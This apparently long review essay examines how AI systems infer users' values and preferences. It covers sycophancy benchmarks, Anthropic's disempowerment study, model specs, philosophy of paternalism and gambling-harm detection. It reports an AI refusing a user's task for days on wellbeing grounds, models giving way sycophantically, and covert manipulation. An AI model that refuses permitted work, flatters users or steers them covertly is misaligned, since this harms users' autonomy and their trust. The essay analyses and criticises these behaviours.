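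The model also consistently overestimated self-direction, which covers independence in thought and action, and underestimated tradition and power. Yun and colleagues suspect that the training data caused this. *Whose Values?* (2025) cites a study by Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha that found a similar pattern. Human readers saw less conservative and more benevolent values in online comments after language models had rewritten them. But the error could also come from what people talk about. Someone may observe every religious holiday and never mention it to a chatbot, and the model sometimes treated silence on a topic as a sign that the person didn't care about it.

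Other errors came from reading too much into a detail. The model gave one man a low score for wealth partly because he mentioned a cheap but good kebab. It gave a shy woman 6 out of 6 for wanting to avoid being shamed, while she gave herself 3 because she didn't much care what others thought of her.

At the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, though some of them may have believed this beforehand, and 7 agreed that it can have them. When participants compared the model's chart of their values with the one from their questionnaire answers, without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 preferred the questionnaire's. Yun and colleagues say they measured how well people felt understood, which can differ from how well the model understood them.

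### What agreement with a questionnaire proves

A questionnaire records what people say about themselves, which is only one side of the gap a detector has to find. A model that predicted everyone's answers perfectly would save them 20 minutes of form-filling, but it could not show that someone's choices depart from her stated values. When a model's output differs from the questionnaire answers, someone still has to work out which is wrong.

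At the study's average accuracy, a system that reported an inconsistency whenever a person's answer differed from the model's by two points or more would flag about 21 of that person's 57 answers.

The model gave two participants 2 out of 6 for caring about nature. One had given herself 5, but she thought the low score was fair because she cared about nature but did little for it, which sounds like a real gap between a value and behaviour. The other had given himself 6 and thought the model had missed something obvious, since he had talked about meditation, which he strongly linked to nature. His mismatch came from a limit of the model. In other cases, the mismatch came from the questionnaire. One woman had misread some of the questions, and another thought that Koreans like her tend to pick the middle of any scale.

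The chats are also self-report, because Day had only what people chose to tell it and no record of whether they recycled or skipped family dinners. The study therefore compares deliberate statements with casual ones, not with records of choices. Casual statements may be more candid. One participant said that he makes himself sound better in surveys, and that the chats go wrong because they lack context. But people also show different sides of themselves to different listeners, and a month of chats with a cheerful bot captures only one side. *Value Faces* (2026) explores these differences by comparing how people present their values across relationships.

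Asking a second model doesn't solve the problem. In *Value Faces*, 12 language models ranked people's values in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.81, but models trained on similar text could easily share the same mistakes. It would be more useful to compare the model's scores with evidence from outside the conversation, such as how people spend their time and money, or what their friends say about them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2025, and newer models may well infer people's values better, but their scores would need to be checked against this evidence just as much.

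### Predicting choices from earlier choices

If statements are unreliable, a system could rely on choices instead. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two in an experiment with 267 American adults. Each person chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between lotteries for them. They then made 13 new choices, which were used to test the agents. Participants were paid based on both their own choices and the agents', so they had a reason to choose carefully and write useful instructions.

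The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Agents given a person's earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones, and agents given the written instructions predicted 71%. Without any information about the person, the model predicted 65%. The 3-point difference between the first two results is statistically significant but amounts to less than half a question out of 13. A standard economic model fitted to the same earlier choices predicted 75%, so the language model had no advantage in predicting choices about risk.

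Much of the difference seems to come from how hard it is to put a preference into words. When Claude wrote the instructions after looking at a person's choices, an agent that followed them predicted 73% of choices. People wrote far shorter instructions, and wrote more about the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning than about expected value. They were also poor at judging which agent suited them. Excluding ties, 56% handed their decisions to the agent that predicted them better, which is not significantly more than chance.

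Both agents were less accurate for people who showed more behavioural biases, by which Ellis and Huang mean certain departures from the standard theory of choice under risk. For example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40. If both chances are divided by four, giving her a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $40, the standard theory implies that she should still choose the $30, but many people switch to the $40. Ellis and Huang looked for up to four reversals of this general kind in each person. Each additional reversal lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points for the agent with choices and 4.1 points for the agent with instructions. Among people with no reversals, the two agents were about equally accurate.

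These reversals may not be mistakes. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show them may have more complicated preferences, which are hard to describe but still affect their choices. For example, someone may value certainty for its own sake. The agent with choices can detect that pattern without determining whether it is an error.

### Why a correct prediction is not an endorsement

The lottery experiment used people's later choices as the correct answers. If someone wrote that she wanted to play safe and then took a gamble, the experiment counted her instructions as wrong. That makes sense for predicting what she will do, but it assumes that her choice reflects what she wants better than her statement does, which is still an open question when the aim is to detect gaps between the two. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when statements and choices diverge, for example because of present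 bias, a person's true preferences may be unclear.

Suppose a student plans each week to study on Sunday evening but watches videos nine Sundays out of ten. An agent that learned from her choices would predict videos and be right 90% of the time, while one that relied on her plans would predict studying and be right 10% of the time. If the agents also acted on their predictions, the first would have videos ready for her and make it easier to skip studying. She might reasonably prefer the less accurate agent, because it would open her notes instead.

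A person's plans don't always reflect her preferences better than her choices do. If she makes the plans only because her parents expect it, her choices may be closer to what she would prefer on reflection, and someone would still have to ask her to find out. A high prediction score can't replace her answer, because an agent can learn to predict a regular temptation as easily as a regular taste. Better prediction may also tempt the people who build such agents to skip asking.

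### When a reading changes what it measures

Asking the student directly also has a problem, because her answer may depend on how the question is asked. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research suggesting that people often form preferences on the spot rather than recall existing ones. People rate a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the numbers are equivalent. Their preferences can also change depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. People tend to like an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no firm preference beforehand. Kanwal and Tran conclude that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation".

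A model that announces what someone values goes further than a neutral question. Suppose that a person rates a value s and the model rates it m. If she moves a fraction w of the way towards the model each time she reads its account, her new rating is

s′ = s + w(m − s)

With s at 5, m at 2 and w at one third, the difference between s and m shrinks from 3 points to 2, then to 1.3, then to 0.9. After three readings the model would count as accurate to within one point, even though it had learned nothing and may have been wrong from the start. People with no settled view would probably move furthest in a self-fulfilling reading like this, and they might also be the people who most want a machine to tell them what they care about.

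In the interviews, one man had given himself 5 out of 6 for wanting his country to be secure and stable. The model gave him 2, with the explanation that this was "not really something I think about". He read this and said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." The topic had never come up in his chats. Yun and colleagues treat his reaction as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. He may have been right to change his mind, but people can value safety without thinking about it much, particularly if they have always had it.

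Other revisions look more like corrections. One participant reread the questions and realized he had misunderstood some of them. The woman who rated herself highly on nature could think back over what she had done for it. Both had something to check the model's account against, while the man who gave up his concern for national security had only a fluent explanation of why the model had found no evidence.

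*AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, a 2026 paper that reflects on the same study, states that the AI reshaped how participants saw themselves. Participants had filled in the questionnaire before the interview, so this doesn't undermine the agreement figures, but it does make their later approval of the model weaker evidence. The AI may also have influenced some of what participants said in the chats. Day told one person that "you've lost touch with your own preferences". If someone accepts a remark like that and starts describing herself in those terms, the scoring model will find evidence for it in what she says.

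### Friends and therapists do this too

The obvious reply is that people have always worked out what they value by talking to someone. A person may admit that she hates her job only after a friend says, "You always complain about that job." Therapists help people do this professionally, and Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health campaigns deliberately shape what people want. If it is acceptable for therapy to change how people see themselves, it seems unfair to object just because a chatbot prompted the change.

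One user in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), a study of AI companions, makes the best case for the reply.

The user felt more confident and more eager for company after opening up to an AI, but couldn't say whether this came from working through problems or from the "raw affirmation that AI is so prone to give". *Intimate Strangers by Design* only partly supports the reply, because a good therapist would try to tell the two apart.

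A chatbot can make people more confident without giving them more insight. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on AI and the self, describes a study by Kollerup and colleagues in which chatbots encouraged people to reflect on their health. Users felt more capable, but they overestimated their ability to diagnose themselves and delayed seeing a doctor.

Yun and colleagues argue that chatbots differ from friends because a friend's motives are easier to understand and a friend has something to lose. They warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system sounds caring while it steers people towards somebody else's ends. That would be manipulation, but friends and therapists can manipulate people too. Not everyone defers to a machine, either. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), an AI rewrote people's accounts of their troubles in a more positive light, and one participant compared the AI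 to a stranger whose opinion didn't matter.

Scale is a more serious difference, because one model can make the same mistake about millions of users, while friends each misjudge people in different ways. If the model overestimates how much people value independence and underestimates how much they value tradition, users who gradually come to accept its account will all shift in that direction.

The reply is a good defence of using a chatbot to reflect, but it doesn't show that the chatbot measures people's values accurately. A researcher who counts revised answers as evidence of accuracy makes the same error as a therapist who tells a client that she doesn't care about her family, then takes her agreement as proof.

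An experiment could test whether people revise their ratings of their own values because a chatbot gave them insight or because it persuaded them. Researchers could record people's ratings, then show half of them the model's real account of their values and the other half an account written for somebody else. If people moved their ratings towards the stranger's profile about as often as towards their own, the revisions would mostly be due to persuasion. The study by Yun and colleagues suggests that this could happen, since some participants gave random answers middling scores because the answers were agreeable and general enough to fit anyone.

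The researchers should also ask again some weeks later. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate chatbot answers immediately and again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation for a trip they had discussed. When people changed their trust ratings, they mostly lowered them, which they attributed to checking the facts and seeing how things turned out. The study is tiny, but people's views of their own values might change in the same way once they have had time to compare the model's account with how they live.

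## Chat assistants when a request conflicts with the user's long-term goal

A woman is training for her first half-marathon, which is eight weeks away. In the spring she told a chat assistant that her main aim was to reach the start line uninjured, and last week she mentioned a sore shin. Today she asks it to plan a session of ten hill sprints, twice as many as she has ever run. The assistant doesn't have to infer her goal from her chats, because she has stated it. It has to decide what to do about the request, and it has at least five options:

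- Comply, and plan the ten sprints.
- Mention the conflict, and plan them anyway.
- Ask whether her shin has recovered or her aim has changed.
- Steer her towards something easier, such as four sprints on grass.
- Refuse to plan the session until the shin is better.

A runner who asks for a sudden increase in training may be impatient after a bad week or unaware of the risk. She may also have decided that she would rather be fast than safe, or her coach may have set the session. The assistant can find out which only by asking, but a runner who has to explain herself before every session will soon stop using it. The assistant can steer her openly by recommending four sprints and saying why, which informs her judgement. Writing down four and telling her that nobody at her level should attempt more is covert steering, which manipulates her.

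A rough calculation shows how the choice depends on what the assistant believes. Let p be the probability that she would withdraw the request after thinking it over calmly with the facts in front of her. Suppose that going ahead with a session she would have withdrawn costs her 10 points on average. A warning costs her 1 point in irritation and persuades half of the people who would withdraw. A refusal also stops half of them, since the rest go out and sprint anyway, but it costs 4 points to anyone who had a good reason for asking. The expected costs are:

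comply = 10p

mention = 1 + 5p

refuse = 5p + 4(1 − p)

The option with the least expected harm is complying when p is below 0.2, mentioning the conflict when p is between 0.2 and 0.75, and refusing when p is higher. These numbers are invented, but refusing will usually require more confidence than warning, because a mistaken refusal does more harm than a mistaken warning. The calculation also assumes that there is a fact about what the user would decide on calm reflection, which some economists deny.

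### How easily a model gives way

Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) introduces GoalPref-Bench, a set of 250 scenarios for testing whether a model will abandon a user's long-term goal to satisfy an immediate preference. One scenario, much like the runner's, involves a conflict between extreme workouts and gradual increases that prevent injury.

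OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the scenarios. Each contains the user's goal, a preference that conflicts with it, and facts the user doesn't know, such as what achieving the goal would take. Each also gives the assistant reasons to be honest and reasons to be agreeable, such as getting better reviews and keeping customers.

Alibaba's Qwen3 235B then played both the user and the assistant for ten rounds. The user's instructions were to resist any advice that required effort, ask for shortcuts and seek reassurance. The assistant's instructions were to consider both her long-term goal and her immediate concerns. After each round, a smaller OpenAI model compared the assistant's reply with its first one and recorded a 1 if the reply now put the user's preference ahead of her goal, or a 0 if it didn't. A reply counted as putting the preference first if it played down what the goal required or agreed that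 the user could have both, but not if it only took a gentler tone.

Kelley and Riedl report that the assistant gave way more often as the rounds went on, with the odds multiplying by about 1.4 each round (0.35 on the log-odds scale). Giving the assistant a short description of the user's age, income and personality made no detectable difference. But when the simulated user also argued from her own experiences, relationships and feelings, the odds were about 4.6 times as high (1.53 on the log-odds scale), although the statistical model allowed this effect to vary from round to round. If an assistant would otherwise have given way 10% of the time, an increase of this size would raise that to about 34%.

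Kelley and Riedl conclude that personalisation gives models a rationale for putting immediate gratification first. Their result supports a narrower claim, because only the user's personal arguments changed the models' responses, while information about her had no effect. The scenarios are designed so that these arguments are excuses. But a real runner who says "my physio cleared me on Monday" is also arguing from personal experience, and the assistant ought to change the plan. The score can't distinguish a model that gives in to an excuse from one that responds to a good reason, because the scenarios define the user's preference as the wrong choice.

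Synthetic users leave out most of what makes the problem hard. They never change their minds about the goal or mention that they have a coach, and they keep arguing for ten rounds because they are instructed to. They also have no real outcomes, such as an injury or a finished race, so the benchmark can't show whether firm advice helps people or just makes them switch to another app. Kelley and Riedl acknowledge the limits of simulated personas, which also tend to drift out of character in long conversations.

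Their experiment on ordinary advice suggests the opposite. Nine models answered 250 personal questions twice, once with a randomly chosen description of a user and once without, and the judging model compared the two answers. The answer with the description was more emotionally validating in 65.8% of pairs, but it accepted the question's framing more readily in only 26.8%, where 50% would mean no difference. So the descriptions led models to comfort people more while also challenging the questions' framing more. In debates, however, a description made models more open to the user's view.

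Kelley and Riedl attribute this to the model's role, which they call "adviser" for personal questions and "peer" for debates. They group the goal conflicts with the debates, but the assistant in the goal conflicts is advising a client, so the explanation doesn't fit very well. The length of the argument may matter more. A model that has been told about the runner's shin might question her first request but still plan the sprints after she has complained nine times.

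### What happens in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related problems in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, so this is partly a company's study of its own product. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't match her values.

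A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm. In the runner's case, there is potential for reality distortion if the assistant agrees that her shin pain is nothing to worry about. There is potential for value judgement distortion if she asks whether skipping a session makes her weak and accepts the assistant's answer, and for action distortion if she lets it make important decisions for her and does what it says. Claude models first filtered out irrelevant conversations, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe in each category.

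Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for the other two were between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on health and wellness, but in less than 1% of those on software development.

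These figures are rough. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it whenever the human rating was not "severe".

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had taken an action that didn't reflect their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and regretted it at once ("it wasn't me"). The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, because they saw each conversation in isolation and a person who regrets something may never come back to say so. However, false alarms could inflate rates this low. Wrongly flagging one conversation in 10,000 would account for more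 than half of the 0.018%.

The researchers examined how people rated such exchanges, using more than 500,000 conversations in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs up than average in all three categories. Ratings were still above average when users had actually come to believe something false, but well below average when they had acted against their own values, partly because regret was one of the signs used to identify this harm. It seems that users can mark a conversation down for a mistake only if they have noticed it.

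The ratings suggest that a company that trained its assistant on immediate approval could end up with one that plans the ten sprints. They don't prove that people prefer to be disempowered, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change the share of disempowering ones.

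### What developers tell their assistants to do

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". Claude should treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them, but also attend to their long-term wellbeing and avoid encouraging reliance that isn't in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection, so Claude can write code for someone without teaching them to program. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favor autonomy.

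OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has a more procedural rule in its October 2025 version. If a conversation seems to be heading away from the user's broader, long-term goals, the assistant should note this briefly and respectfully, then respect the user's decision once the user understands the concern. Under other sections, the assistant should not flatter users, moralise, or pursue aims of its own, such as selling them more of OpenAI's services. The October update added a section that discourages isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant.

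Under both sets of rules, the assistant would do roughly the same thing for the runner, mentioning the shin and then planning the session if she still wants it. The rules differ more in how much they leave to the model. OpenAI's rule specifies a sequence of steps that an outsider could check in a transcript. Anthropic prefers to cultivate judgement and worries that rigid rules generalise badly. For instance, a model trained always to recommend professional help might learn that it is the kind of entity that protects itself first. A model using judgement can take account of how sore the shin is, but its judgement is harder to check, and Anthropic says that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the document.

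Human advisers face the same problem under legal duties. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) propose that some AI systems should follow the rules for fiduciaries, such as doctors, lawyers and trustees, who owe their clients loyalty and care. One justification is that clients can't specify in advance everything they want an expert to do. The runner, similarly, couldn't have listed in the spring every request she would want her assistant to question. A duty of loyalty would forbid the company from letting its interest in keeping her as a customer affect the advice. The duties that Benthall and Shekman list for AI assistants include being open about what the system optimises and adequately asking for the user's input.

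The duty of care gives less guidance about the sprints. In finance, the law defines this duty through an expert standard of prudent investment, which takes the place of each client's particular wishes. A standard of prudent training would suit most runners, but it would be wrong for one with an unusual body or aim. Benthall and Shekman's procedure also requires the designer to assess the client's best interests before anyone can be loyal to them, so the duties don't determine what those interests are.

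### When Claude sent people to bed

In the spring of 2026, Claude became known for telling people to stop working and rest. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in the *Fortune* article *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* that hundreds of users had described this on Reddit over several months. Some found it thoughtful, while others pointed out that Claude often had the time wrong. One user was regularly told at about 8:30 in the morning to rest and continue the next day.

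In *Don't trust your AI bot!*, the writer Katherine Brodsky (2026) recalls that Claude refused to do a task because she was too depleted, and told her to drink some water and go to sleep. She thought it was probably right. But it kept refusing over the following days, apparently because it treated them all as the same evening, and agreed only when she explained that several days had passed and she had rested.

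This is one person's account, but it shows how a reasonable guess can turn into a bad one. Claude may have been right that she was tired on the first night, but it then failed to update. Because it took the more drastic step of refusing instead of mentioning its concern, she lost days when she might have been only briefly irritated. As far as her account shows, she had not set a goal of resting that evening, so Claude assumed the goal and misread her behaviour.

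Nobody has established why this happened. Sam McAllister of Anthropic called it "a bit of a character tic" that the company hoped to fix in future models. According to IBM's *Why is Claude telling you to go to sleep?* (2026), he also said that Claude sometimes tells him to sleep in the daytime, and that it is very useful when right but can be too "coddling". Some users blame the constitution's passage on wellbeing. Experts who spoke to Quiroz-Gutierrez suggested that Claude was repeating phrases from its training data, following hidden instructions, or winding up because the conversation was near the limit of how much text it can handle at once. If Claude was repeating phrases or winding up, it might not have made the judgement about users' health that its messages seemed to express.

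A simpler design is to suggest breaks based on session length, as OpenAI did when it introduced reminders for long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. A timer can't detect whether a user is tired, but it also doesn't depend on guessing the time of day, and users can dismiss the reminder.

### Warning, compelling and consenting in advance

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may force an adult to do something only to prevent harm to others. He thought the person's own good justified argument, persuasion or pleading, but not compulsion. By that standard, an assistant could mention the runner's shin, ask about it and openly recommend an easier session. A refusal is harder to judge. It doesn't compel the runner, who can easily find a hill session elsewhere, but it would come closer to compulsion if she had no other source of advice.

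Mill also describes a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if a fall is possible but not certain, only the man can judge whether the risk is worth taking, and others should warn him and let him go. Ten sprints on a sore shin are a risk, so the assistant should warn her and then help. Mill makes an exception for children, for people who are delirious, and for people too excited or absorbed to reflect. To apply the last exception, an assistant would have to detect her state of mind from a typed request, and the sleep messages give little reason to think it could.

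The philosopher Gerald Dworkin allowed for more interference. In his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, he argued that rational people might agree in advance to some limits on themselves, as insurance against their own irrational moments. Odysseus, for example, ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas. If the runner had told the assistant in the spring to refuse any sudden increase, however much she begged, its refusal would carry out her own instruction, just as a phone enforces limits its owner has set. But she only stated a goal, which doesn't authorise anyone to enforce it.

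Dworkin also put a heavy burden of proof on whoever interferes, and required them to use an alternative that doesn't restrict liberty if one exists. A refusal fails that test if a warning would work. He later distinguished weak paternalism, which interferes with means that would defeat a person's own ends, from strong paternalism, which overrides the ends themselves. Objecting to the sprints is at most weak paternalism if she still wants above all to reach the start line, but it is strong paternalism if she would now rather have a thrilling few weeks than a finished race. The wording of her request doesn't show which she prefers.

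### Better off, as judged by themselves

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised a gentler approach in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge changes how options are presented to predictably alter behaviour, without forbidding any option or significantly changing financial incentives. It is meant to make people better off, "as judged by themselves". The assistant could list the four sprints on grass before the ten hill sprints, and let the runner choose either with one word.

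However, she could make that judgement in the spring, today or after the race, and her answers may differ. Sunstein later conceded that the test doesn't always pick out one option. It works well when people have clear preferences beforehand, or when they recognise a self-control problem and want help with it, but less well when the nudge shapes the preference by which they later judge it. If the assistant keeps steering the runner towards gentle training, she may come to love long, slow runs and be glad of its advice, but she might have been just as glad if it had planned the sprints and she had come to love racing.

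In *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* (2024), Sunstein discusses "choice engines", AI systems that help people choose products and services. They could supply missing information and counteract biases that lead people to harm their future selves. Economists call these harms "internalities". For example, a runner who does sprints on Tuesday might spend the next week resting an injured shin. Sunstein wants to preserve a high degree of freedom of choice because people care about different things. An engine with information about the runner could give her better advice than a general training rule would.

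He also warns that the people who control a choice engine may use it to exploit the biases it could correct, and that the engine may have its own biases, including some that humans don't share. Telling someone at breakfast time to go to bed looks like an example of such a bias.

### Whether there is an inner chooser to recover

Thaler and Sunstein describe good decisions as the ones people would make if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that this description treats a human being as a consistent chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists who try to remove the errors from people's choices assume they will be left with the inner chooser's preferences, but no psychological theory shows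 that such a chooser exists.

Their main argument uses a cafeteria customer who takes whichever is at the front, cake or fruit. They imagine giving someone like him perfect reasoning, attention and self-control. He might still feel more like cake when he sees it first. His preference would then depend on the display, with no error of logic or fact to correct.

The runner's preferences may shift in the same way. She might want hill sprints after watching a race on television and gentle jogging after reading about stress fractures. If both desires survive full information and careful thought, the assistant can't find her real preference by correcting her mistakes. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden proposes judging arrangements by the opportunities they give people to get whatever they may turn out to want. An assistant that followed this proposal would offer her both sessions and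 let her choose.

The objection is stronger against inferred goals than against stated ones. The runner said in spring that she wanted to reach the start line uninjured, and the assistant can remind her of that without assuming an inner chooser or claiming that this is her true preference. It goes beyond the evidence only if it treats her spring statement as authoritative and dismisses today's request.

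Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman object on different grounds in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020). They argue that inconsistent preferences aren't necessarily irrational, since people often discover what they want by trying things. They also say that a would-be helper has to know the person's true preferences, how large her bias is, how it interacts with her other biases, and how much she already compensates for it.

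The assistant's correction could fail just because the user already compensates for her own habits. Suppose the runner always finishes 60% of whatever is on her plan, and knows it. She asks for ten sprints because she wants to run six. If the assistant quietly cuts the plan to six, she runs three or four. Rizzo and Whitman wrote mainly about governments, which have to set one policy for millions of people. A chatbot can ask this runner how many sprints she usually finishes, which removes part of the problem. But Rizzo and Whitman also worry that mild interventions lead to stronger ones, and Brodsky's experience of advice that became a refusal is at least a small example.

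*In Defense of Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2021) is the economist Douglas Bernheim's reply to critics of this kind. He denies that his method needs an inner chooser, and accepts that people may form their judgements on the spot. The method excludes only choices in which someone misunderstood her options or their consequences. Among the remaining choices, one option counts as better than another only if she never picks the other when both are available. If her choices conflict, the method does not rank the options.

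If the runner thinks her shin is just stiff when a scan shows a fracture, her request for sprints is based on a misunderstanding and doesn't count. Correcting her is the one step that Mill, Sugden and Bernheim could all support. Suppose instead that she understands the risks. In the morning she would choose four sprints on grass over ten on the hill, and in the evening the reverse. She would never choose ten on the hill in worn-out shoes. Bernheim's method rules out the worn-out shoes but doesn't determine whether the grass or the hill is better for her.

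Bernheim's method answers the objection from Infante and his colleagues. But unlike O'Donoghue and Rabin, Bernheim doesn't discard the evening choice merely because it favours the present, so a runner who knows all the facts and gives in to temptation anyway may get no correction. The method is therefore more useful for correcting mistakes than for correcting weakness of will.

Someone has to decide when a request rests on a misunderstanding. A runner who asks an assistant to add hill sprints before a race may know the injury statistics and still fail to imagine three months without running. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that every attempt to correct people's preferences relies on outside value judgements, for example about what "full information" means. They would rather have AI systems represent both a preference and the reasons behind it. If the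 runner had explained that she entered the race to run it beside her sister, the assistant could ask whether the hill sprints are worth the risk of missing that. She might answer that her sister has dropped out, so that reason no longer applies. Edelman and colleagues admit that their approach is still mostly theoretical.

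## Gambling operators that detect loss of control

A gambling operator seldom knows what a customer planned to do, but it has an exact record of what he did on its site. Suppose a man deposits £20 on a Friday night and loses it on an online slot machine by eleven. He deposits another £20, then £50. At one in the morning he wins £300 and asks to withdraw it, but ten minutes later he cancels the withdrawal, and by three he has lost all the money.

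### What operators can see

Several of these events are familiar warning signs. One such sign is chasing losses, which means gambling more to win back money already lost. To find it in account records, researchers have looked for three or more deposits within 12 hours, or a deposit less than an hour after the previous bet. *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) reviews this work. It also cites a study of 2,696 customers of the betting company bwin, in which people who cancelled larger withdrawals were more likely to bar themselves from the site later. Since October 2021, British rules have forbidden operators to let customers cancel a withdrawal, which removes the temptation without anyone having to detect it.

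The cancelled withdrawal looks most like a failure of self-control, because the man reversed his own decision within minutes. But he may have mistakenly believed that the machine was due to pay out again, or remembered a match he wanted to bet on. Repeated small deposits are also ambiguous. Some people top up £20 at a time because they can't stop, and others because it helps them keep track of their spending.

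Operators can combine such signs into a score. The Senet Group, an industry body, developed nine markers of harm after meeting with five large companies, including Sky Betting & Gaming. The markers include failed deposits, gambling late at night, and making 20 or more deposits in 28 days. Each marker scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 8 out of 27 triggers the mildest intervention. When McAuliffe and colleagues applied the markers to bwin's data, fewer than 1% of players reached that threshold on an average day.

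### What British rules require

Operators in Great Britain have to look for signs of harm from the moment a customer opens an account. The Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction*, a code that binds most online operators, lists seven kinds of evidence they must use:

- how much the customer spends
- patterns in that spending
- time spent gambling
- gambling behaviour
- contact from the customer
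- use of gambling management tools, such as deposit limits
- account indicators

When a customer shows mild signs of harm, the operator must respond in a way that suits the customer and do more if the first attempt fails. When the signs are strong, it must stop marketing to the customer and block new bonuses. It must also use automated processes to respond promptly to strong signs, have a person review how those processes worked in each customer's case, and let the customer contest any automated decision. An operator that breaks the code can lose its licence, be fined or face prosecution. The Gambling Commission adds in its guidance that action works best when operators identify harm early.

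Each operator decides what counts as a strong sign, however, so one that sets a high threshold can keep sending bonuses. As a check, operators must contact at least as many customers as the published rate of problem gambling would predict. This check is weak because it counts contacts without showing whether they reached the right people. If the published rate were 2%, an operator with 10,000 customers could meet the requirement by contacting 200 at random, about four of whom would have a problem.

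### Predicting a questionnaire score

Auer and Griffiths tested how well account data can identify people who report a gambling problem. A European online casino gave them the records of customers who had filled in the Problem Gambling Severity Index, which asks nine questions, such as whether the person has borrowed money to gamble. A score of 8 or more out of 27 indicates probable problem gambling. The researchers removed people who had answered implausibly fast, including most of the 60 who had ticked "almost always" for everything. Of the remaining 945 players, 248 (26%) scored 8 or more.

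The researchers trained two kinds of model on 80% of the players, using each person's previous 30 days of gambling, and tested them on the rest. The better one was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.729, meaning that it would give a randomly chosen problem gambler a higher risk score than a randomly chosen player without a problem about 73% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

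Auer and Griffiths describe this as high accuracy, which seems generous. The test group contained about 189 players, perhaps 50 of them problem gamblers, so by a standard approximation the true figure could be between about 0.64 and 0.82. Auer also works for neccton, which sells player-tracking software. But Luquiens and colleagues, whom Auer and Griffiths cite, found almost the same figure (0.73) in a study of online poker players, so the result is probably about right.

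The problem gamblers deposited less in total, an average of €432 over the 30 days compared with €631 for the others, and gambled on fewer days. On the days they did gamble, they lost €68 on average, while the others won slightly more than they lost. They also made more deposits per session and more often played until they had less than €5 left.

Auer and Griffiths think the totals were lower because 46% of the problem gamblers had taken a break from the site in that month, compared with 12% of the others. An operator that looked only at total spending would therefore overlook many people who were already trying to stop. The number of breaks was also one of the model's most important inputs, so the model partly detects customers who have noticed the problem themselves. Naive customers, who see no need for a break, would presumably be harder to find.

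### Questionnaires and self-exclusion

Many other studies try to predict self-exclusion, in which a customer asks the operator to bar him. Self-exclusion is a commitment device, and a model can learn to predict it without questionnaires. *Online Problem Gambling* mentions an early example, in which Braverman and Shaffer sorted 530 sports bettors by their first month of betting, and reports that 70% of the high-risk group later excluded themselves or closed their accounts. In *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers*, models trained on customers in some countries also worked reasonably well in others. The signs of future self-exclusion included several deposits in one session, several payment methods, and earlier use of limits or self-exclusion.

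Self-exclusion is a poor substitute for a diagnosis, though. Catania and Griffiths found that just over half of the players who chose a six-month closure did so within a week of opening their account. Some may have had trouble elsewhere and reconsidered, but others had probably just lost interest. In the casino data, about 198 of the 945 players had taken a break, and roughly 114 of these were problem gamblers according to the questionnaire. If the questionnaire is right, treating every break as a sign of a problem would be wrong about 42% of the time and would miss more than half of the problem gamblers.

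The questionnaire also has weaknesses. People may deny a problem or rush through the questions. These players had also found it unprompted in the site's "Responsible Gaming" section, so the 26% can't be applied to customers in general. The questionnaire is probably still the better standard, because its questions are at least about harm.

Even a truthful answer doesn't show that a person acted against his own judgement. Someone who thinks a run of losses makes a win more likely can ruin himself while doing what he believes is sensible. Conversely, a wealthy customer may break his own resolution every night and still score low because he can afford the losses.

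### Why most flagged customers may be fine

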